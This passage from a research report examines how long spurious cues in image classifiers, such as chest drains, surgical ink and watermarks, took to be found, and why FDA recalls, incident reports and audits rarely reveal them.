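| xBD, neighbouring buildings | Dataset; responders used models trained on it | November 2019 | December 2022 | December 2022, more fully in October 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
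| Moleanalyzer Pro, scale bars | Marketed product | 2017 or December 2018 | January 2021 | January 2021 | 2 to 4 years |
| Moleanalyzer Pro, surgical ink | Marketed product (version uncertain) | 2017 or December 2018 | October 2019 | October 2019 | 9 months to 2 years 9 months |
| ChestX-ray14, chest drains | Dataset for research models | September 2017 | July 2019 | September 2019 | 1 year 10 months |
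| Stanford skin-cancer network, ruler | Research model | 2017 | 2018 | None | About 1 year |
| Early COVID-19 X-ray models, source of the images | Research models | Early 2020 | April 2020 | April 2020 | Under 4 months |

The table leaves out models that researchers trained to study shortcuts, such as the hip fracture and pancreatic cancer models. Nobody released those models before testing them, so there is no delay to measure.

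### Uncertain dates

Several of these dates are less certain than they look. The NIH Clinical Center (2017) announced the release of ChestX-ray14 on 27 September 2017, but the date of discovery is less clear. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, described the drains in July 2019 in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), but he had already criticised the dataset on his blog on 18 December 2017. A figure from that post, reprinted in *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting*, shows wrong labels for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. If the post also mentioned drains, the delay was under three months rather than 22.

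Sources disagree on when Moleanalyzer Pro launched. FotoFinder dates the product to 2017 on its own timeline, but a company press release carried by Business Wire (2018) on 27 December 2018 calls it new. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* reports that the Heidelberg group ran its ink tests from August to November 2018. If the later launch date is right, the researchers finished testing about a month before the launch, and the entire nine-month delay was due to publication.

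The delay is least certain for The Cancer Genome Atlas, which has no single release date because the US government began the project in 2006 and added tissue for years afterwards. The COVID-19 models also lack an exact start date, but nobody could have trained one before patients' X-rays became available in early 2020.

An earlier report of any of these cues may also exist in a talk, a forum or a company's internal files, which would make the true delay shorter.

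### Where the clock starts

A cue often sits in a dataset for years before anyone builds a product on the data. If a hospital publishes X-rays in 2018, a company launches a product trained on them in 2022, and a researcher reports a cue in 2024, the delay is six years from the dataset's release and two from the product's launch. The first figure is how long researchers took to notice the cue, and the second is closer to how long patients were exposed to it.

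The horse watermark is an extreme case of how much the delay depends on the starting point. The files in Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues' *PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Complete Dataset* are dated June and November 2007, about eight years before the first report of the watermark. But *Analyzing Classifiers* both trained the horse classifier and exposed the watermark, so the delay is zero when measured from the classifier's training.

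For the COVID-19 models, measuring discovery time from the date of the oldest dataset would be misleading, because the cue didn't exist until someone combined that dataset's images with X-rays of infected patients from another source. The oldest dataset, ChestX-ray14, dates from 2017. DeGrave and colleagues took their uninfected images from it, and it had already been used the same way for several published models.

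For xBD, it makes little difference whether the delay is counted from the dataset's release or from its first use in a disaster, because the two were only months apart. *xBD* (2019) appeared in November, and the Defense Innovation Unit says the competition's top entries helped responders during the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020. The shortcut was first reported about three years later.

An estimate of how many deployed systems rely on undiscovered cues would ideally use discovery times measured from when a product goes on sale or into use. Only the two Moleanalyzer entries in the table start from the launch of a marketed product. Both concern the same product, whose launch date is uncertain by more than a year.

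### Suspicion, measurement and warning

The table measures the time to the first public report, which can be anything from a remark to a controlled experiment. For the ruler, no report went beyond a remark. For the horse watermark, the 2015 study showed that removing it from a picture completely changed the classifier's saliency map. In February 2019, more than three years later, Lapuschkin and colleagues published the tests showing that the watermark changed the classifier's answers.

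It took two months to go from describing the chest drain problem to measuring it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes made by a public copy of CheXNet. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without drains. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present, found drains in 80% of them, and could compare the model's performance on the two groups.

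The first measurement for xBD, by Melamed and colleagues in December 2022, used only artificial images and 45 real isolated damaged buildings. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested nine models on all the real buildings in the dataset's official test set, and also moved buildings between neighbourhoods. Dating the discovery to this fuller evidence would make the delay almost seven years instead of three.

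Correcting a problem can take longer than discovering it. In April 2020, Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray, removing most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what remained (*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*). The results were similar to those from whole images, so the collections contained cues unrelated to the disease. Ten months later, *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) re-examined earlier work by the same team that wrote it. Many of the images in that work came from PDFs of published papers, with unknown processing and sometimes no known origin. The 2021 paper noted that most papers on the subject were still using the same sources.

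The xBD warning had little visible effect either. Agencies used xView2 after the Turkish earthquakes of February 2023, about two months after Melamed and colleagues published their results. Guo and colleagues observe that newer damage-mapping methods use the neighbourhood more, for example by passing information between adjacent buildings. These designs raise the overall score.

Industry took up the drain problem somewhat faster. By 2021, two years after the first measurement, Siemens Healthineers was training prototypes on images with outlined pneumothoraces. Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, evaluated a commercially available chest X-ray network separately on patients with and without drains in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021).

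The ink study and Winkler and colleagues both warned users of Moleanalyzer Pro in the same papers that reported the measurements. But advice in a medical journal may not reach every clinic that owns the product. NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, records in its *Regulatory information* that the British regulator had reported no safety issues with Moleanalyzer Pro or three similar products.

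### Why the observed delays are too short

The table can only contain cues that someone has already found. A system released three years ago can contribute a delay of one or two years, but not six. Statisticians call this right truncation. It keeps long delays out of the record, so the average delay among known cases is too low.

Suppose that 1,000 systems with a spurious cue go on sale on the same day, that discovery takes five years on average, and that the chance of discovery stays constant over time. About 18% of the remaining cues then surface each year. If the rate is $\lambda = 1/5$ per year, the share discovered within $w$ years is

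$$P(T \le w) = 1 - e^{-\lambda w},$$

which for three years is $1 - e^{-0.6} = 45\%$. The average delay among those discovered cases is

$$E[T \mid T \le w] = \frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{w\,e^{-\lambda w}}{1 - e^{-\lambda w}} = 5 - \frac{3 \times 0.549}{0.451} \approx 1.35 \text{ years}.$$

After three years, the record will therefore contain 451 cases with an average delay of 1.35 years. This can make discovery look quicker than it is, because the other 549 cues will take an average of eight years from launch to be found. Waiting longer corrects this only slowly. After ten years, 86% of the cues have been found, but their average delay is still only 3.4 years.

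The observed average also says very little about the true one, as the same calculation shows for other values.

| True average delay | Share discovered within three years | Average delay of the discovered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 78% | 1.14 years |
| 5 years | 45% | 1.35 years |
| 20 years | 14% | 1.46 years |

The known cases look almost the same whether discovery takes five years on average or twenty. Suppose a group of systems has been deployed for three years and their spurious cues are discovered at a constant rate. If discovery takes five years on average, the cases found so far will have taken an average of 1.35 years to find, and about half of the cues will still be hidden. If it takes twenty years, that average will be 1.46 years, and about six out of seven cues will still be hidden. Telling the two averages apart with reasonable confidence would require about 240 discovered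 cases.

Assuming a constant chance of discovery is probably too optimistic. Some cues are harder to find than others, and people find the easy ones first. The cues that remain after a few years are harder to find than average, so long delays are more common than the formula predicts.

### Correcting for the missing cases

The standard correction is reverse-time analysis, which Stephen Lagakos and colleagues developed in the late 1980s to study how long an HIV infection takes to develop into AIDS. Researchers knew the date of infection for patients infected by a blood transfusion, but their records covered only those who had already fallen ill. Slow cases were therefore missing from the records, just as slow discoveries are missing here.

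The method works backwards from the longest delay. At each delay $t$, it considers only the cases that had surfaced by then and whose systems are old enough for a delay of that length to have been observed. Call their number $n(t)$, and let $d(t)$ be the number that took exactly $t$ years. The estimated share discovered within $s$ years is

$$\hat F(s) = \prod_{t > s}\left(1 - \frac{d(t)}{n(t)}\right).$$

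Here is the calculation for discovery within four years, using the nine cases and taking 2017 as Moleanalyzer's release date:

- At 15 years, only The Cancer Genome Atlas and PASCAL VOC are old enough to count. One of the two took that long, which leaves a factor of 1/2.
- At 8 years, six cases count and one of them, PASCAL VOC, took that long, which leaves 5/6.
- At 5 years, seven cases count and one of them, ModelDerm, took that long, which leaves 6/7.

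The product, 36%, is the corrected estimate. A plain count of the table gives 67%, because six of the nine cues were discovered within four years.

However, the 36% estimate is unreliable because it depends heavily on one case, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Without that case, the first factor disappears and the estimate rises to 71%. The case also has the most debatable start date in the table. Its delay would be much shorter if measured from the first pathology models trained on the archive rather than from the archive itself.

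More cases of the same kind would only partly solve the problem. The method assumes that the delay does not depend on when a system came out, but researchers now have better tools and look for shortcuts more often than they did in 2007. It also treats the cases as independent, but one group found both Moleanalyzer cues, and the audit that covered ModelDerm also examined four other classifiers. The result is always a share of the cues found within the longest period on record, here about twenty years. Cues that nobody ever finds are not in the data, so reweighting the known cases cannot account for them.

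### What made discovery faster or slower

Public attention probably explains much of why the spurious cues in COVID-19 models were found so quickly. Many groups were working on the same problem with the same few data collections, and a sceptic could repeat the training in days. But the data were also public and anyone could see the cues, so we can't separate the effect of attention from the effects of these other factors in this case.

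The watermark in the PASCAL VOC pictures went unreported for eight years, even though the pictures were public and anyone could read it. People rarely look through 9,963 images one by one. The saliency method that exposed the watermark appeared in July 2015, and the report followed in December. People still had to read the maps this method produced, and they could miss things. The same group later inspected maps for all twenty kinds of object by hand without noticing that one network used the blue padding around aeroplanes. They found it only when software sorted the maps into clusters.

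Access to the model helped the Adelaide radiologist discover its reliance on chest drains. John Zech had published a working copy of CheXNet, so the radiologist could examine its errors without training a model. The top five entries in the xBD competition were also public, on GitHub, and 75 published works had cited the dataset by the time Melamed and colleagues examined it, but the competition's pixel-by-pixel scoring obscured the problem. They saw it once they scored each building separately.

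A visible cue is easiest to discover when the person looking knows what it means. A radiologist recognises a chest drain as a sign of treatment, while a programmer may see only a thin white line. Software can narrow the search. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically grouped the pneumothorax images by how the network represented them, drains appeared in 84% of the group with few errors and 17% of the group with many. A developer could have done this on the day the model was finished, but would still have needed someone to recognise the drains.

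Follow-up tests can come years after a cue is first found. The Heidelberg group took 15 months to move from ink to scale bars, using the same kind of test on the same product. Follow-up on the drains took longer. In November 2022, three years after the first measurement, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported the same pattern in CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays, with an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. Pedersen and colleagues were still testing a newer model for the drain shortcut in August 2026, almost nine years after the release of ChestX-ray14.

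## Do recalls and incident reports reveal spurious cues?

The published studies of recalls, safety notices and incident reports describe no case in which a spurious cue was identified. This is only weak evidence that marketed products don't rely on spurious cues, because the official categories don't include them and a wrong answer caused by one looks like any other wrong answer.

### How a product reaches the US market

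The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software, by three main routes. Premarket approval is the strictest and is mostly for high-risk devices. The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. The third route, 510(k) clearance, is for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. By July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's public list (96%) had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

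The list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026 (Mesko, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). The true number is uncertain because the FDA finds the devices by looking for AI terms in public summaries. The FDA itself calls the list "not a comprehensive resource" (quoted by IntuitionLabs). It also regulates only some of the AI used in health care (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

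A company seeking 510(k) clearance has to show that its product is about as safe and effective as the predicate. It can often do this with stored images, so it seldom needs a prospective study, which enrols patients first and then records how the product performs on them. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Three devices had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some companies run prospective studies without registering them, but the FDA's own summaries report such studies for only 53 of the 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023.

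Stored images can contain the same cue as the training images. If most of the pneumothorax patients in the comparison have chest drains, a product that detects drains could perform as well as a predicate that detects pneumothorax. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from predicates without AI, which could not have learned a shortcut. A prospective study could also miss the reliance on drains if it reported only overall accuracy.

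After launch, manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause one if they happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days. Importers and hospitals are required to report too, and individual doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

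In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules. Recalls are nearly always voluntary, and the correction can be a software fix. But companies do not label every software update as a recall. A manufacturer that found its model using chest drains as a shortcut and retrained it could release the new version as a routine update, leaving no public sign of the problem.

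### What the recall studies found

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Seventy-nine of those recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

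Many of the devices were new, so there had been little time for late recalls. The same truncation makes discovery times look short. Lee and colleagues also estimated a survival curve, which adjusts for different lengths of follow-up. It put the share of devices with a first recall at 3.4% within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. Even after this adjustment, the risk was highest in the first year. Faults that users notice quickly, such as software crashes, would produce this pattern, whereas the known spurious cues typically took two to three years to be found.

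The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on past data and 2.0 for those tested prospectively. Tinglong Dai, the study's corresponding author, told MedTech Dive that clinical testing is "not required, and so people don't do it".

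The link between validation and recalls is weaker in a later study. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until the end of August 2024. Forty-three were recalled, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those with missing information.

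Much of this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. They estimated the hazard, which is the risk of recall at a given moment for a device not yet recalled. The hazard for devices with missing information was 1.39 times the hazard for devices with a study, but the 95% interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the hazard was higher.

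Hardware made a much larger difference. Companies recalled 29 of the 239 products that combined software with hardware (12.1%), but only 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). This might explain part of Lee and colleagues' result, since they did not adjust for hardware. For example, a scanner with an added AI feature may have no clinical study and later be recalled for a mechanical fault. Hardware also limits what recalls can reveal about shortcuts, because two thirds of the recalled products included it.

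### Where a shortcut would appear in the recall data

Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined the root causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. The causes come mainly from manufacturers' own investigations. Software design accounted for 68 recalls (42%), and 37 (23%) were still "under investigation by firm".

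The 42 causes recorded for medical devices in general include employee error, packaging and a missing expiry date. None refers to training data or to confounding, in which a model relies on a factor that accompanies the disease but is not a sign of it. A manufacturer that found that its model relied on such a shortcut would probably choose "software design", which it would also use for a programming error.

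Ren and colleagues classified incident reports and safety notices using a different set of categories, with 27 types of problem. Manufacturers issue safety notices in Europe when they correct a product already in use. A shortcut could fall under three of these types: wrong output, faulty software, or use that differs from what the manufacturer expected.

| Study | AI devices | Devices recalled | Recalls counted | Likeliest category for a shortcut |
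|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 | 182 | Diagnostic or measurement error (109 recalls) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 | Not given | Output, software or usage problem |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | 162 | Software design (68 recalls) |

The 109 diagnostic or measurement errors could include a few shortcuts, but the category covers any device that gives a wrong reading. More detailed descriptions of recalls mostly point to other faults. By November 2024, manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices cleared by July 2023. The reasons included low battery life, flipped images, software that could bring up another patient's scan, and lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head. The recall that most resembled a shortcut was for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, but low sensitivity can have many causes.

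European safety notices do not provide the missing evidence. Ren and colleagues found 179 notices about 39 of the devices on the websites of regulators in 18 countries. Their paper reports no notice that named a spurious cue, but it groups the notices into broad categories, so its results might omit a cue mentioned in a notice's text.

The British regulator had reported no safety issues with Moleanalyzer Pro, yet ink and scale bars caused many false alarms, so a clean safety record does not rule out this kind of error. This is only one product, but it is one of the few for which anyone can compare the official record with a direct test.

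### Incident reports

Companies must file incident reports even when they do not recall the product, so these reports might reveal more than recalls do. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Nearly two thirds concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, neither of which diagnoses disease from medical images.

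Most of the reports about imaging describe mechanical faults. Of 266 reports about machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021, 184 concerned one model of mammography equipment, with problems such as parts that moved unexpectedly or scans that stopped midway. Only 25 of the 266 described an error by an algorithm, such as an inaccurate heart rate or a wrong estimate of blood flow.

The reports also lack details that could help someone recognise a shortcut. If a product relied on the look of images from one manufacturer's scanner, its errors would probably cluster at certain hospitals. But none of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and 32% lack its date.

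#### Why one error is not enough

A single wrong answer often does not count as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a fifth of patients with that score should be healthy. If the device gives the same score to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated, but a report about any one of those patients would not show it.

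The same problem applies to shortcuts. Suppose a product detects 90% of pneumothoraces in patients with drains and 50% in patients without them. If a hospital sees 40 pneumothorax patients with drains and 20 without in a year, the product misses 4 in the first group and 10 in the second. Each of the 14 errors looks like the occasional miss any product makes. To find the pattern, someone would have to collect the missed cases, note which patients had drains, and compare them with the 46 cases the product caught. If staff report one miss in twenty, the hospital will file less than one report a year on average.

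Staff also have to notice the errors. A radiologist who sees a pneumothorax that the software missed will usually just record the correct diagnosis. If the radiologist misses it too, staff may discover the error only when the patient gets worse. A false alarm can be even harder to recognise. If ink makes a network flag a harmless mole and a doctor removes it, the laboratory finds no cancer, but that is common after precautionary removals.

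Even when patients are harmed, staff may not connect the harm with the device, may not know how to report it, or may work somewhere that rarely reports such events. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* cites all three as reasons why device incidents are poorly reported.

The manufacturer may also investigate only the individual case. In January 2019, a HeartFlow heart analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result. The error emerged after the patient developed serious chest pain and had another scan, and HeartFlow attributed it to a mistake by one of its analysts. That explanation may well be right, but investigating a single case would not show whether a model makes more errors on images from a particular scanner.

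Some errors caused by shortcuts could count as the user's fault. If a product's instructions tell doctors to keep ink out of the picture, a company could classify a false alarm on an inked mole as a usage problem. Ren and colleagues found usage problems in the records of 31 devices, 12 of which were recalled. They do not suggest that any of these problems involved a spurious cue.

### What the public summaries disclose

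The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. Readers could in principle use these summaries to judge whether the manufacturer tested for shortcuts, but those for the 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 often left out basic facts.

| Information | Summaries that omitted it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 47% |
| Sample size | 53% |
| Number of sites | 82% |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 96% |
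| Sensitivity | 76% |
| Specificity | 78% |

Among summaries that gave the number of sites, the median was four. Four sites may be enough to expose a cue tied to one hospital, but not a cue that all four share, such as chest drains.

Only 60 of the 691 summaries (8.7%) compared groups of patients, most often by sex or age, and one of them compared skin tones. Such comparisons appeared in 2.5% of summaries before 2021 and 19% since. But equal accuracy for men and women would not show whether a product relies on signs of a particular scanner or a drain in the image. A more informative summary would report results separately for patients with and without drains, as Seah and colleagues did for a commercial chest X-ray network.

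Manufacturers may have done tests that the summaries omit. The FDA publishes what it calls "releasable information" but leaves out most of the material in the applications, as Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Outsiders can therefore check little of the testing, and they can't conclude from gaps in the summaries that the companies tested little.

### What regulators now ask

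In January 2025 the FDA addressed the problem more directly in draft guidance on the data and documentation that makers of AI devices should provide. It warned that a model can learn features specific to certain scanners or clinical sites that have little to do with the patient's condition. But FDA guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can follow it only for the cues it thinks to check.

Binding requirements tend to address the size of an error rather than its cause. On 30 November 2026 the FDA published a final order on software that analyses pictures from swallowable cameras. The order sets conditions to control risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). A test for false positives can expose reliance on a spurious cue only if enough of the test images show the cue in healthy patients.

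The FDA may issue more guidance on AI, which is among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. None of the products already on the list used generative AI as of September 2026, so that consultation does not directly concern them.

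Babic and colleagues propose a change that would be better at revealing spurious cues. They imagine a skin-cancer model that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, so it wrongly flags more harmless moles on pale patients. No single report would reveal this. They suggest that manufacturers compare the product's answers for pairs of medically similar patients and send the FDA a performance update every quarter. This comparison resembles the tests with and without ink, but the manufacturer would have to run it. It would still reveal a spurious cue only if the paired patients differed in that cue.

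In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to issue safety notices about corrections to products in use. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including checking training data for bias and monitoring systems after sale. These checks could reveal reliance on a cue such as chest drains if the developer labels which images show drains and compares results with and without them. But a 2026 amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so they have not yet produced any evidence about medical products.

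### No comparable record for remote sensing

Damage-mapping software has no equivalent of the FDA's device list, incident database or recall system, so an agency that finds a misclassified building has no standard public place to report it. The public evidence consists mainly of developers' accounts of their own deployments and occasional academic checks, such as a comparison of damage maps with the known condition of Turkish hospitals and clinics.

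There is also no formal way to turn a research finding into a warning to users. No public record shows whether the agencies that used xView2 after the Turkish earthquakes knew about the published evidence against it or changed how they used the maps.

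## How often do models fail when many are tested on purpose?

Published cases and recalls can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other systems people checked without finding a fault. Calculating a rate requires a known number of systems, the same test for each, and a rule for what counts as failure. The studies that come closest to meeting these conditions found failure rates from zero to 100%, largely because they define failure differently. Nearly all of them tested research models or datasets rather than deployed systems.

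### Radiology models at new hospitals

The largest count comes from external tests. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) searched PubMed for peer-reviewed studies, from January 2015 to April 2021, of external tests on deep-learning algorithms that diagnose disease from radiology images. They found 83 studies covering 86 algorithms. Nearly half of the algorithms analyzed chest images, and almost three quarters used X-rays or CT scans (AuntMinnie, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*).

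| Change in AUC on the external test | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.10 or more | 1 | 1% |
| Gain of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 | 3% |
| Change of less than 0.05 either way | 40 | 47% |
| Loss of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) lost at least some performance. This overstates the problem, since chance alone would lower about half of the scores even if the new hospitals were no harder. The larger changes are better evidence, because chance would produce about as many large gains as large losses, yet 42 algorithms lost 0.05 or more and only four gained as much.

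The 86 algorithms are not a random sample, because most developers never run an external test. Those who do may be more careful than average, and some may not publish bad results. Both effects would make the true share of large losses higher than 24%. Yu and colleagues list publication bias as a possible limitation of their review.

Yu and colleagues found no significant effect of either the size of the training set or the number of institutions it came from on how much performance the algorithms lost, as Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports. With 86 very different algorithms, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the result doesn't support the hope that companies can avoid the problem just by collecting images from more places.

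### Lost accuracy without a shortcut, and the reverse

As the invented hospitals showed, a drop in an external test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shortcut. For a model that looks only for chest drains, the size of the drop depends on how closely drains accompany a pneumothorax at each hospital. Suppose drains appear in a share $p$ of the patients with a pneumothorax and a share $q$ of those without one at the training hospital, and in shares $p'$ and $q'$ at the new hospital. The model's AUC then falls by

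$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p-q)-(p'-q')\big].$$

If the shares are the same at both hospitals, the AUC does not fall. If they change from 70% and 10% to 60% and 20%, the AUC falls by 0.10, the minimum for the bottom row of the table.

Even a gain in performance on external images can be misleading. Yu and colleagues warn that these images may contain a marker or text that reveals the diagnosis, or may show only easy cases. The largest gain in their review was on a public collection of very straightforward breast ultrasound images.

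The review also could not separate shortcuts from other causes of lost accuracy, so the observed 24% of algorithms with a loss of at least 0.10 fits a wide range of shortcut rates. Suppose half of the algorithms that use a shortcut lose that much. The total would be 24% if 30% of all algorithms use a shortcut and 13% of the rest lose as much for other reasons. It would also be 24% if only 5% use a shortcut and 23% of the rest lose as much for other reasons.

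### COVID-19 models

Reviewers can also assess a model without running it, by examining how researchers built it. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) did this in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* for models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays or CT scans, or predict how ill a patient will become. They found 2,212 papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020, selected 415 whose titles or abstracts looked relevant, and kept 319 after reading the full texts. Excluding papers with poorly documented methods left 61.

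Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the 61 papers they reviewed described a model of potential clinical use. The version published in 2021 covers 62 papers and reaches the same conclusion. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the review as a single incident, so incident counts are a poor measure of how many models are faulty.

The reviewers rated every paper's risk of bias in four areas: the choice of patients, the image features, the diagnosis and the analysis. Fifty-four of the 61 papers (89%) had a high risk in at least one area. The choice of patients was the most common problem, putting 45 papers at high risk. Some used public collections to which anyone could contribute images, so nobody could be sure which patients had COVID-19. Others used control groups that differed markedly from the infected patients, such as groups of children.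 A model trained on infected adults and healthy children can score well just by telling adults from children.

The 89% is best read as the share of papers with a design flaw serious enough to make the results untrustworthy. A high risk of bias does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the ratings also covered small samples and weak statistics. But only 13 of the 61 papers reported an external test, which could have revealed a shortcut, and one of those 13 used an "external" collection that already contained the training images.

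### Adding a disease to an X-ray

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested models directly, using an image generator of the same name that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray from a written instruction. The researchers took X-rays with no abnormal findings and made six edited copies of each. Each copy was meant to show one new finding: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass.

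They ran the originals and the copies through four publicly available models. Two came from the TorchXRayVision software library, and the others were the large pretrained models ElixrB and Ark+. A model failed if adding one finding changed its scores for the others, and all four failed.

Cooke and colleagues measured these changes by rank. If an X-ray scores higher for hernia than 30% of images before the edit and higher than 70% after it, the change is 40 points. Ark+'s scores changed least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points.

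Some of these changes may be correct, since a model is right to report an enlarged heart when the edited image shows one. Two radiologists who checked 800 edited images often saw an enlarged heart that the edits were not meant to add. It appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, where it is medically plausible, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show other findings.

This does not explain why a lung mass would raise the score for a hernia. Cooke and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to give sicker patients higher scores for everything. But generated images can also differ from real ones in ways that people cannot see, as the contrast detective showed with synthetic X-rays. Because the researchers compared real originals with edited copies, the models may have reacted partly to traces of the editing. Running the originals through the generator without adding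 a disease would help separate the two effects.

The researchers also trained a new model on NIH X-rays and edited copies of them, then tested it on real images from other hospitals. On PadChest, its AUC for hernia was 0.898, compared with 0.784 for the TorchXRayVision model trained on NIH images alone. Traces of editing cannot inflate a score on real images, so the result supports the shortcut explanation, although extra training images can also help for other reasons.

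A large change in an X-ray's rank may not change the diagnosis. Hernias are rare, so an X-ray could move from the 30th to the 70th percentile and still fall far below the threshold for reporting one. All four models respond to irrelevant disease, but the study doesn't show how many false alarms this would cause in a clinic.

### Backgrounds in plant pictures

Other audits count the datasets in which a spurious cue is available. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, examined eight public collections of plant pictures, seven of them agricultural, used for tasks such as identifying weeds or crop diseases. They trained four types of network on whole pictures from each collection, then tested the networks on squares 20 pixels wide, cut from the corners and centre of new pictures. The squares mostly showed soil, sky, other vegetation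 or a laboratory surface.

The networks did better than chance on these squares in six of the eight collections, and by at least ten percentage points in four.

| Collection | Chance | Accuracy on whole pictures | Accuracy on small squares | Small squares, equal numbers per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 50% | 92.2% | 91.1% | Two of four networks above chance |
| DeepWeeds | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | Near chance |
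| OpenSprayer | 50% | 93.4% | 70.2% | All four networks above chance |
| Cassava | 20% | 71.3% | 33.6% | One network above chance, one marginally |
| Sugarcane | 9.1% | 77.5% | 16.9% | Not tested |
| PlantVillage | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% | Not tested |
| Oxford 102 | 1.0% | 86.2% | 1.7% | Not tested |
| PlantDoc | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% | Not tested |

The last column matters because some categories are much larger than others. If half of the pictures belong to one category, a network that names that category for every square scores 50% without using the background. Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the top four collections with equal numbers of pictures per category. The effect disappeared for DeepWeeds and held up across all four networks only for OpenSprayer, so "six of eight" is a generous count. Even where the effect persists, the square may contain part of the plant, especially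 if it comes from the centre.

The test can also understate the problem. PlantVillage looks like a mild case in the table, but *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes an earlier model that reached 49% accuracy after training on only eight background pixels from each PlantVillage picture, compared with 2.6% for chance. A network trained on whole pictures may use this background signal in them but fail to recognise it in a magnified square.

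### Spurious cues in ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) studied 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 picture categories, chosen mainly because several models did especially well or especially badly on them. For each category, they took the five internal features that contributed most to a network's answer. Five paid online workers then looked at the pictures that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant area highlighted. A feature counted as spurious if most of the workers placed it in the background or on a separate object.

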